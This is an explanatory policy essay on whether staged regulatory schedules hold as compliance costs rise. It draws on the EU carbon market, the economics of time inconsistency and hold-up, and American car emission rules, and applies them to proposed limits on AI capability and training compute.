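# Do Staged Limits on AI Capability Hold When Costs Rise? Evidence from Fixed Regulatory Schedules

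## What a staged schedule of capability limits is

A staged schedule is a rule that sets in advance a series of dates and a stricter requirement that takes effect on each. Each date and its requirement form a stage. Legislators have used staged schedules for car exhaust, ozone-depleting chemicals, biofuels and light bulbs. Some lawmakers and AI companies now want to slow or cap the growth in what AI systems can do, and a staged schedule is one way to write such a limit into law. Early stages tend to be cheap to meet, but later ones can be expensive. By the time the later stages take effect, the government may prefer not to enforce them, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

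The European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS) is a working example. Companies in the system need allowances for the CO2 they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances every year. According to *The Price of Uncertainty* (Hermwille, 2026), the total shrinks each year by 4.3 percent of the emissions of a reference period (2008 to 2012), and by 4.4 percent from 2028, with the last allowances reaching the market in 2039. Companies get some allowances free. For products that the EU's carbon border levy covers, a separate schedule cuts free allocation to zero by 2034, in small steps at first and much faster from 2029.

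Governments phase in a strict requirement, rather than imposing it at once, mostly because factories and power plants last for decades. An owner who knows in 2026 what the rule will be in 2034 can build the next plant to meet it instead of scrapping one that still works. *Comment on "Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy"* (Holland, 2012) describes phasing-in this way, as time for businesses to anticipate and prepare. Replacing equipment over many years also spreads the cost, so that no single year's customers or shareholders bear all of it. A strict goal is also easier to adopt when its costs are years away. A steel company that would fight the loss of its free allowances next January may put up with losing them in eight years, and many of the legislators who vote for the change will have left office by then. But the company also has those eight years to get the date postponed.

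### Two ways to limit capability

A capability limit is a legal or agreed ceiling on how capable an AI system may be. A regulator can set one directly, as the highest result a model may achieve on test tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A limit can also use a more abstract measure, such as perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

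Tests measure the capabilities people worry about, but a model must be trained before anyone can test it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers this a serious problem for the most dangerous systems, because once such a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy has been deleted.

The indirect method is to cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which developers can estimate before the run begins. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is practical to regulate. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict access to chips far more easily than access to algorithms. Operations are easy to count and report. Finally, a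 few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips.

The best-known compute thresholds in law impose duties on developers who exceed them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. A capability limit set at one of these thresholds would instead forbid the training run itself.

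Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and it seems to be getting worse. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training, and developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might need only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation when it is used. A training cap set at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss the second model by a factor of a hundred. Some narrow models with dangerous abilities also need little compute, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Ansari concludes that training compute is useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but is not enough to base a whole regime on, which seems right.

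A law can allow both methods. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, an American bill, would let a federal testing body set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### What "stricter" means for AI

With exhaust gases, stricter means a smaller number. With AI the word covers three rather different arrangements.

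In one kind of staged schedule, the ceiling on capability rises, but more slowly than developers could advance without it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis of how to regulate a technology whose dangers are still unclear, treats a speed limit as a cap on how far anyone may scale up the technology per unit of time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing similarly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. A rising ceiling can become stricter over time because its cost depends on the gap between what the law permits and what developers could otherwise do, and that gap grows. Suppose developers could double some measure of capability every year, but the ceiling rises by half every year. After one year, the permitted level is three quarters of the attainable one. After four years,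 it is less than a third, although the rate in the law has not changed.

A ceiling can also fall. For training compute there is a technical reason to lower it: Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Take a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and suppose the aim is simply to hold capability where it is. At the low estimate the ceiling has to come down to about 10²⁵ within two years. At the high estimate it has to come down to about 3 × 10²², which would bring far smaller developers under the rule. So a compute ceiling that falls on paper may do no more than keep capability level, and one that stays put lets capability rise. (A ceiling that fell in terms of capability itself would be a much harsher thing, because developers would have to withdraw models that customers already use.)

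The remaining arrangement lets developers keep increasing capability without a fixed ceiling, but requires stronger safeguards at each level, such as better security against theft or closer monitoring of what the model does. The legislative outline that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 30 November 2026 includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This is still a staged schedule, but its stages have no set dates. Each stage takes effect when a developer reaches that level of capability, which may be years earlier or later than legislators expected. The developer partly controls the timing.

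### Why the later stages cost more

Compliance cost is what regulated parties pay or forgo, including lost revenue, to meet a stage. It can rise over the life of a schedule for four reasons, which are worth separating because legislators can foresee some much better than others.

The most predictable reason costs rise is that companies make the cheap reductions first. A manufacturer fixes leaks and tunes its machines before it rebuilds the factory. For an AI developer, the cheap measures would probably be documentation and some extra testing, and the expensive ones would be months of delay or being barred from training a model at all. Anyone who drafts a schedule can anticipate this and space the dates accordingly.

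Costs can also rise because a needed technology does not arrive. Some schedules are technology-forcing: companies cannot meet the later stages with the technology available at adoption, and legislators are betting that the deadline will lead to its invention. If it doesn't, the cost of compliance jumps, and companies may have to close down. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, made an argument of this kind about the ETS on 11 February 2026. He told an industry meeting in Antwerp that the system was meant to cut emissions while enabling companies to produce without carbon, and that if this was not achievable, Europe should be open to revising or postponing it. Pachocki's proposal contains a similar bet. Developers would stay below the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, so if the research goes badly, the limit would last much longer than planned.

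The cost of a limit can also rise without any technical problem, because what the limit rules out has become more valuable. A ceiling on AI capability costs a company almost nothing while few customers would pay for anything above it. Once they would, the company loses revenue every month it stays under the ceiling. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that holds back fears losing its customers for good. Barnett expects strong incentives to build even models he calls catastrophically dangerous, because they would be so capable. He also lists society's growing dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the option of restraint. This source of cost seems to affect industries like cement only mildly, but it could be the main one for AI.

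 Demand for cement does not multiply within a year or two, and demand for more capable AI models might.

Finally, rivals that the rule doesn't cover may gain. A chemical company that exports from Europe competes with American and Middle Eastern plants that run on cheaper feedstock, and Hermwille notes that the carbon border levy protects European producers only in their home market. In AI, the rival may be a state. Barnett says a country that slows its developers while others don't risks falling behind, so he thinks lasting restraint needs international verification. How much rivals gain depends on what foreign governments do, which the legislators who write the schedule can't control.

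A company's complaint about cost is weak evidence that it cannot pay. The heads of BASF and Evonik, two German chemical companies, have campaigned to reform or even abolish the ETS. Yet BASF plans to spend 12 billion euros on dividends and share buybacks from 2025 to 2028. Hermwille infers from this that BASF lacks promising investments in Europe more than it lacks money.

### Revision and credibility

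A revision is any change to a stage after adoption. It can be a delay, a weaker limit, an exemption, a new way of counting, or repeal. Current proposals to change the ETS include most of these. Some would stretch the path so that the last allowances are issued in 2045 or 2050. Others would prolong the free allowances or let companies count emission cuts made abroad. Relief under an escape clause is not a revision, because the rule already allows it under stated conditions.

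New ways of counting are the easiest changes to overlook, because the date and the number stay in the law while the requirement shrinks. The EU's AI threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers the newer sources of capability in reasoning models unless someone interprets it quite broadly. A regulator could loosen or tighten a compute ceiling considerably just by deciding which operations count.

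When the goal is a fixed total, delaying one stage makes the remaining stages harder, and so makes further requests for relief more likely. Hermwille calculates that if the EU issued allowances until 2050 without permitting more emissions overall, emissions would have to fall by about 18.7 percent every year from 2030.

Credibility is the extent to which those affected by a stage expect it to be enforced as written. Nobody can observe it directly, but it has observable effects.

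One piece of good evidence that companies believe a requirement will take effect is that they invest years before the deadline. According to Hermwille, the German steelmaker Salzgitter began to consider a far-reaching conversion of its plants largely because the EU had announced the end of free allowances. Subsidies or customers' wishes can also prompt early spending, however.

Where the rule creates tradable permits, their price is another trace. Hermwille writes the expected future price of an allowance as

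expected price = q × (price if the cap holds) + (1 − q) × (price if the system collapses)

where q is the probability that the system survives politically. Suppose an allowance would be worth 100 euros under a secure cap and nothing after a collapse. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected price drops from 90 euros to 80, with no change in the cap. The formula is crude, since most revisions fall well short of collapse, but Merz's speech in Antwerp came close to a test of it. The speech altered no allowance, yet the carbon price fell sharply. So did the shares of Salzgitter and of the cement maker Heidelberg Materials, both of which had put billions into cleaner production. The three falls ranged from 8.6 to 12.3 percent. If investors had regarded the carbon price purely as a burden on these two companies, the shares should have gone up.

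Carbon prices are harder to interpret over longer periods. In *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*, Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024) studied the tenfold rise in the carbon price between 2017 and 2021. They argue that two reforms that cut the supply of allowances cannot fully explain the rise, and that companies had also come to look further ahead and to believe in the cap. In a press release from PIK (2024), the climate research institute in Potsdam, Pahle cautions that a falling price may mean that cutting emissions has become cheaper, or that companies have stopped believing in the long-term cap.

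Stated expectations, in surveys or company reports, are the third trace and probably the weakest, because a company that wants a rule removed has a reason to predict its removal. They may still matter for AI, where there are no permits to trade, but investment would be better evidence. A developer that pays for a training cluster far larger than a future ceiling would allow presumably doubts that the ceiling will hold, although it could also be planning to use the chips to serve customers.

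### Where AI schedules stand

No binding schedule of AI capability limits has been tested. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act and two rival bills were still proposals in early December 2026, and most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. A separate bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily halt some advanced models remained in committee, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues thought it was unclear what form their AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

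Companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines concern supervision within the companies, so a developer could meet all of them while training the most capable model it can afford.

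## Why a government may not carry out the later stages

A government can announce a later stage honestly and then abandon it, even if its aims have not changed. Once companies have acted on their expectations, enforcing the stage is no longer the best policy, even though announcing it was. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave this problem, known as time inconsistency, its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. It is the article's key insight, according to the background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which Kydland and Prescott shared.

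One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and nobody would if people were sure it would never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People expect this, so they build, and the army's engineers follow with dams and levees. Governments do sometimes keep promises of this kind, as they do with patents. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, yet few people want governments to cancel patents after the fact, because inventors would stop inventing.

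The article also gives the argument in symbols, for two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what companies do in each period, π₁ and π₂ the policies, and S the resulting value to society. What companies do in period 2 depends on everything before it, so x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). What they do in period 1 depends partly on the policy they expect later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). A government that waits until period 2 takes x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ at which

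∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could fix π₂ at the start, and be sure of keeping to it, would include one more term:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision. It is zero only if companies ignore future policy or if their early decisions don't matter. Neither is true of a staged schedule, since the later stages are announced early so that companies will prepare for them. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in period 2 need not be shortsighted. It may weigh the whole future correctly, but companies have already made the decisions it wanted to influence.

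### Companies that do not prepare

In regulation, the early decision is usually an investment. Many standards are affordable only if companies have spent years redesigning their products, and a company that hasn't done so can truthfully say just before the deadline that compliance would now be ruinous. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) illustrates this with American fuel economy rules, which Congress passed in 1975 for cars from model year 1978 onwards. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers petitioned for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it only once those model years had started. By then carmakers had no time to redesign their cars, so if the government had refused, they could have complied only by restricting which cars they sold.

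*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) compares this to a hold-up, in which companies force the regulator to drop a rule by not investing. Suppose a stage brings society a benefit of €10 billion. Compliance costs the industry another €6 billion if it has first invested €3 billion, but €15 billion if it hasn't invested. Abandoning the stage does the government harm equivalent to €P billion, which might come from lost votes, a lawsuit or embarrassment abroad. The government therefore enforces the stage only if the cost of compliance at that point is at most €(10 + P) billion.

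| Industry's choice | Cost of compliance | Government if P = 2 | Government if P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests 3 | 6 | Enforces; industry pays 9 in all | Enforces; industry pays 9 in all |
| Does not invest | 15 | Drops the stage; industry pays 0 | Enforces; industry pays 15 |

When P is 2, the industry expects a cost of 9 if it invests and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't invest, and the government drops a stage whose benefit of 10 would have exceeded its cost of 9. When P is 5, not investing would cost the industry 15, so it invests, and the government keeps the stage without incurring P. Any smaller P would fail, because P has to cover the gap between the stage's benefit (10) and the cost of compliance for an unprepared industry (15). The government therefore needs a stronger commitment when being unprepared makes compliance more expensive.

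Companies rarely know P exactly. If they think that a government facing an unprepared industry would enforce with probability q, not investing costs them 15q on average, and they invest once q exceeds 0.6. So credibility doesn't have to be perfect. Kleit's model, in which a company chooses how much to invest and each further improvement costs more than the last, gives a smoother version of the same result. In its final period, the share of the socially best investment that the company makes is

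share = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + (1 − p)b)

where p is the chance of relief, and a and b are the cost parameters for early and late improvements. If late work costs three times as much as early work, a company that sees an even chance of relief still makes 80 percent of the best investment. At an 80 percent chance of relief it makes half, and when it is certain of relief it makes none.

Companies can also raise the cost of a stage by building too much, as the householders on the flood plain did. If an AI developer sells thousands of businesses a product that depends on capabilities above next year's ceiling, the ceiling becomes more expensive to enforce, whether or not the developer intended that.

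### Good excuses and bad ones

Now suppose that after the industry has invested its 3, an unforeseen cost of 8, perhaps from a shortage of a key material, raises the cost of compliance from 6 to 14. With P at 5, the government still enforces the stage, and society pays 14 for something worth 10. A government that could change its mind freely would rightly drop the stage.

The device keeps the government from dropping the stage for good reasons as well as bad ones. No value of P in this example avoids the problem, because P must be at least 5 to stop the industry from holding back but below 4 to let the government give way after the accident. If the accident were large enough to add 10 to the cost of compliance, bringing it to 16, the government would drop the stage even with P at 5. Whether legislators should want the device depends on the probability of the accident, s. The stage is worth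 1 − 8s on average, so a rigid commitment is better than no stage as long as s is below one in eight.

An escape clause can list valid excuses in advance, but it is hard to write one that an unprepared industry can't use. California's climate law AB32, for example, lets the governor adjust its targets in the event of "extraordinary circumstances, catastrophic events, or threat of significant economic harm" (Karp 2008, *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*). An industry can create a threat of significant economic harm by not investing to meet the targets.

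A better clause would grant relief only to companies that had really tried, but to do that the regulator would need to know what they could have achieved. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models a technology-forcing standard that the regulator cannot commit to. In the model, an industry that decides jointly how much to invest has a reason to invest too little if the regulator has incomplete information about the industry's potential to innovate. The regulator has trouble telling whether a disappointing result means that the engineering was hard or that the companies barely tried.

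A government can sometimes do better by not committing to a policy in advance. D'Amato and Dijkstra consider an industry of very many small companies in which a new technology turns out either expensive or cheap to use, and only the companies know which. If the government sets its policy before they invest, they may invest too much or too little for the true cost. If it waits until they have invested, it can infer the cost and reach the outcome it would have chosen with full information. This result relies on no single company being large enough to influence policy by holding back. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, so I would put more weight on the hold-up models there.

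### When companies compete

So far the industry has acted as a single company. Suppose instead that it consists of three equal companies, each of which can invest 1 and then comply for 2, or not invest and comply for 5. With P still at 2, the government tolerates a total compliance cost of up to 12. If no company invests, the total is 15 and the government drops the stage. If just one invests, the total is 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 and the government enforces it.

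So one prepared company can be enough to keep the government from dropping the stage, and its working product also makes it harder for the other two to claim that the standard is impossible. Preparing costs that company 3, when it could have spent nothing. But if the stage is enforced, its rivals must each spend 5 and raise their prices or withdraw products, which brings it extra business. It will prepare if that business is worth more than 3. Honda was in roughly this position under the American exhaust limits of the 1970s, which it could meet early.

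Even without such a gain, competition changes the outcome. If each company expects the other two to invest, it expects the stage to hold and invests too, because it would rather pay 3 than 5. If each expects the others not to invest, none does, so either expectation proves correct when all the companies share it. Karp finds the same split in an industry of many small companies with pollution allowances they can't trade, where either all invest or none do. A company in that position can't predict the regulator because it can't predict its competitors, and it can't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

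Tradable permits remove the split in Karp's model. As more companies invest, the price of a permit falls, which makes investing less attractive to the rest, and the industry settles at a single level of investment. Gersbach and Glazer find that permits can overcome hold-up where an emissions tax may not, even if nobody trades them. It's not obvious how this would carry over to AI, because developers could trade shares of a total compute budget but would have nothing to trade under a ceiling on what any one model can do.

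*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) uses a four-step model to measure how much competition can help when a regulator can't commit to a standard. The regulator announces a standard, companies decide how much to innovate, the regulator revises the standard based on the result, and the companies then compete for customers. In the paper's numerical example, a lone company doesn't innovate if the regulator can't commit, and the regulator settles for removing 77 percent of the pollution per unit of output, compared with 90 percent under commitment. The regulator achieves 83 percent of the largest possible welfare gain without commitment and 98 percent with it. With two competitors, the difference almost disappears (99 percent against 100), because if one holds back, the other can innovate and drive up its rival's costs.

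Puller even finds more innovation without commitment than with it when one company can meet the standard moderately more cheaply than the other. The company with lower costs then innovates to bring about a stricter standard, which would hurt its competitor. Puller warns that all these results are sensitive to the functions and numbers he chose. They also require an innovator to keep most of the benefit. When 80 percent of each company's innovation leaks to its rival, neither innovates. That may be a problem in AI, where methods spread quickly between developers.

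The lone company in Puller's model holds back partly because the regulator will tighten the standard if the company finds a cheap way to cut pollution, a response known as the ratchet effect. Similarly, a company that easily beats the second stage of a schedule may fear that the third will be made stricter than the law specifies. A government that wants early investment therefore has to convince companies that it will neither tighten nor weaken the schedule.

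The companies that favour enforcement aren't necessarily serving the public. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which may have benefited everyone except its competitors. But in 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that some changes to petrol could cut emissions fairly cheaply, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it.

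### How lobbying acts on a schedule

Lobbyists can try to influence each part of the government's comparison: its estimate of compliance costs, how much importance it gives them, and P.

The cost estimate is the easiest part for companies to influence, because they know their own costs and the regulator mostly learns about those costs from them. In the example with P at 2, an industry that could comply for 6 only has to convince the government that the real cost is above 12. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the car industry typically opposes emission standards by citing high costs, technical infeasibility or widespread economic harm, but in most cases the effect on vehicle costs was modest or regulators phased the final rules in gradually. However, some of the costs may have been modest because the industry won more time through the phase-ins.

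How much the cost matters depends on who bears it. A benefit of 10 billion euros spread over 400 million people is worth 25 euros each, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator about that. Each of the three unprepared companies faces a bill of 5 billion euros, and its managers, workers and suppliers know which law is responsible. If their pressure leads the government to count each euro of industry cost as 1.50, it will value the cost of compliance by an unprepared industry at 22.5 billion euros instead of 15 billion. P then has to be 12.5 billion instead of 5 billion.

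This pressure grows as a stage's start date approaches. Years ahead, a company that predicts its own closure isn't very convincing, because it can still invest and comply at a total cost of 9. Shortly before the date, only the option costing 15 is left, and the company can plausibly threaten to close a factory in a particular town. Companies thus have a reason to wait before asking for relief, as the carmakers did in 1984 and 1985. A threat to move abroad can work similarly, and a company can use it more than once. *Unobservable investments, limited commitment, and the curse of firm relocation* (Pollrich and Schmidt, 2014) models a regulator that offers a company terms to stay in each of two periods but can't see whether it has invested in the meantime.

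Postponing a stage by a year or two would be a mild concession if the companies used the time to invest. But they face the same choice as before, and they now have evidence that P is low.

### Commitment devices

A commitment device makes it harder or slower to abandon a later stage. The most direct way is to raise P. If the numbers are in a statute, an agency can't change them without the legislature. If they are in a treaty, other governments have a say. Court review forces an agency to justify a change with evidence, and an anti-backsliding clause forbids it to replace a standard with a weaker one. None of these is absolute, because a legislature can usually repeal what it has enacted.

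Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone notices a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They mention, as one possibility, a two-year delay between Congress passing a new economic policy rule and the rule taking effect. If a staged schedule had this delay, relief that a company requested just before a deadline would arrive two years too late, so the company would have to ask while it still had time to invest.

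Legislators can also hand enforcement to people who want to enforce. Kleit notes that if hold-up always worked, American carmakers would never have installed pollution controls in the 1970s, but they did, after complaints and some delay. He argues that the agency always prefers to enforce because its budget and prestige depend on the congressional committee that wrote the standard. The president may prefer to grant relief, but companies don't know whether he is strong enough to overrule the agency, so some invest to be safe. Heyes and Kapur (2010), in *How Green Should Environmental Regulators Be?*, point out that how "green" a regulator is affects the incentive to develop new pollution controls as well as the strictness of the rules at any moment.

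Having several stages also gives the government some reason to keep to the schedule. In Kleit's model, if a president grants relief at the first stage, companies learn that he can, and they don't invest early for the second. The prospect of losing that investment can be enough to stop him from granting relief. In the worked example, though, a following stage that holds is worth only 1 (10 minus 9), so the fear of losing it adds just 1 to P. No stage follows the last one, so if companies know the government's preferences exactly, they expect it to drop that stage. The government then has no later stage to protect by keeping the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. Uncertainty about the government prevents this in Kleit's model, but reputation still protects the final stages least, and they are usually the expensive ones. An approaching election weakens the effect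 of reputation further, since a president may care much more about voters this year than about investment in the next period.

Other devices reduce the cost of complying without changing P. One is a subsidy, but its design has to account for hold-up. Suppose P is 2 and the government offers to pay for the investment of 3. The industry should refuse, because if it accepts, the stage will hold and it will owe 6, whereas if it refuses, it will owe nothing. If the government instead does the work itself, for example by funding public research and giving away the results, compliance will cost 6 whatever the companies do, and the government will enforce the stage even if P is zero. For cases where public money is short, Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, explore schemes in which taxes on companies pay for the subsidies that overcome hold-up.

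Banking serves a similar purpose in a permit system by letting companies that cut emissions early keep their unused permits for later, stricter years. Moreno-Bromberg and Taschini (2018), in *Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption*, agree that this rewards early investment, but warn that a large stock of saved permits makes it more likely that the regulator will have to intervene when the economy changes unexpectedly. They instead propose a price guarantee, under which the regulator would pay a set amount for each unused permit held by a company that has adopted cleaner technology. The regulator could finance this partly or wholly from fines. The guarantee keeps the permit price from falling so low that investing becomes pointless, one of the situations that tempt regulators to intervene.

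Governments can also change who gains from enforcement. Under tradable permits, a company that has invested in compliance loses money when the government relaxes the cap, as Salzgitter's shareholders did after Merz's speech in Antwerp. Companies also gain from enforcement if complying early lets them sell to customers their rivals can't serve. Both approaches lead part of the industry to lobby for the schedule, which statutes and subsidies don't do reliably.

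*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a related reason for companies to want a rule. It models two companies that build a product in sequence. A generalist develops a general-purpose AI model, then a specialist adapts it to a particular use, and they share the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

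In the simplest version of the model, safety is the product's only attribute. In an illustrative example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally between the two companies, and each company's cost is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3. If a rule requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 1.8, the generalist can add nothing, because the specialist must then supply all 1.8 units to comply. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, and the generalist's profit rises to 3.6. This is the backfiring in the title, and it happens because the rule guarantees the generalist a level of safety that it previously had to help pay for.

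If the regulator instead requires at least 1.2 units of safety from the generalist and 2.4 in the finished product, each company adds 1.2. Safety rises to 2.4 and both companies earn 3.36, more than without any rule. Each had been doing too little because it bore the full cost of its own work but received half the revenue. The regulation commits each company to do more on condition that the other does too, which is what Laufer and colleagues mean by a commitment mechanism.

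The commitment in this model is between the companies. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator sets the standards once, from outside the game, and enforces them with strict penalties, so in the terms of the worked example P is as large as it needs to be. Without that assumption, the government could excuse only the generalist and hold the specialist to 2.4. The generalist would then add just enough to keep the specialist in business and would earn almost 4.8. Both companies prefer the pair of rules to no rules, but the generalist would do better still by lobbying for its own exemption.

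## Two American car schedules: exhaust limits from 1970 and electric cars from 1990

American carmakers have twice faced a staged schedule that required technology they did not yet have. The first, which Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act in 1970, limited the pollutants in car exhaust. The second, which the California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted in 1990, required electric cars to make up a minimum share of each large manufacturer's sales. Neither schedule took effect on its original dates. Yet by 1975 most new American cars had a device for meeting the exhaust limits, while electric cars remained rare in California until the 2010s.

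### Ninety percent in five years

Until 1970, a 1965 law let the federal government set exhaust limits only at levels that were already feasible, and the technology developed slowly. In 1967 the responsible cabinet secretary complained that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand", a remark quoted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), the later court ruling on the first deadline. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement restricted what they could tell each other about pollution devices and barred them from filing joint statements with regulators, according to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare. The carmakers therefore entered the 1970s with legal limits on their ability to act together like the single company in the hold-up models.

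The amendments of December 1970 dropped the feasibility test. Cars of model year 1975 had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, an ingredient of smog) than the government had allowed in 1970. In model year 1976, nitrogen oxides had to be 90 percent below their 1971 level. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated these percentages into limits of 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles.

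Congress added an escape clause that let EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if four conditions held: the suspension was essential to the public interest, companies had made all good-faith efforts, they had shown that the technology would not be available in time, and the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise. The good-faith condition is the kind of test that theory supports, but in its first decision EPA did not settle whether the companies had met it. EPA remarked only that carmakers kept their suppliers at arm's length, which slowed the work.

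### The refusal of 1972

Volvo and three big American carmakers applied for the extra year in the spring of 1972, as did International Harvester, which made light trucks. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all on 12 May. He had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run the full 50,000 miles, so EPA had to predict how cars would perform:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

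Whether a car passed depended almost entirely on the factor used to project its emissions from 4,000 to 50,000 miles. For Ford's hydrocarbons, EPA used 0.80, which implies that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.27 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.22 at 50,000 miles with EPA's factor and pass, but 0.68 with the Academy's and fail. General Motors had mostly tested a different type of catalyst, so EPA took the untreated exhaust of a GM engine and calculated what would remain after it passed through a catalyst that other companies, mainly Ford, had tested.

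The carmakers appealed, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back. Judge Leventhal wrote that EPA's legal power to shut down a company whose cars failed to meet the limits "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on making cars. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said that Congress would step in if a shutdown were imminent.

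George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was safer than wrongly granting one. If the technology failed to arrive, EPA could still grant relief later, but it could not take back a suspension that companies had relied on. Leventhal replied that late relief would hurt the company that had prepared best. By 1974 the production lines would be running, and if one of the three big companies then missed the limits, the government would probably relax them to what that company could meet. Ford, which seemed to be ahead, would be left with cars that cost more and drove worse than they needed to under the relaxed limits. In the earlier example with three companies, the prepared one gained because enforcement hurt its rivals. Late relief removes that gain, so a company that expects it has less reason to get ahead.

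The judge also thought that a year's delay would do little environmental harm, since 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. He therefore considered a wrong refusal riskier than a wrong suspension, and required EPA to show that its predictions were reliable. But the court didn't grant the suspension, and it insisted that the 1976 deadline was absolute. It thought the option of a suspension made strict limits easier to defend.

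One part of the ruling narrowed the schedule's coverage but left its limits and dates unchanged. International Harvester had asked for relief only for its own vehicles, but the court read "light duty vehicles" to mean passenger cars, which exempted every manufacturer's light trucks from the strict limits.

### Catalysts for California

Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits on 11 April 1973, for reasons given in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' hearing record, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). By then the technology had improved a good deal. Three of six cars in GM's latest test fleet met the limits after 50,000 miles, and two more almost did. EPA judged that models making up 66 percent of sales could almost certainly pass.

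These results came from the catalytic converter, a metal can in the exhaust pipe with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal, on which carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons burn to carbon dioxide and water. Even a mediocre converter destroyed about 80 percent of the carbon monoxide and half the hydrocarbons. A 1975 control system would cost about $160 more per car than a 1973 one, including $57 for the catalyst. Lead ruins the coating, so EPA had ordered oil companies to make suitable unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

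Ruckelshaus was worried about mass production. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had made them on that scale. He said he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings, since they had an obvious interest in predicting trouble. But two suppliers of catalyst parts also predicted trouble, even though they would lose business if the limits were delayed. A regulator who can't trust an industry's account of its own costs can sometimes ask the companies that would profit from enforcement.

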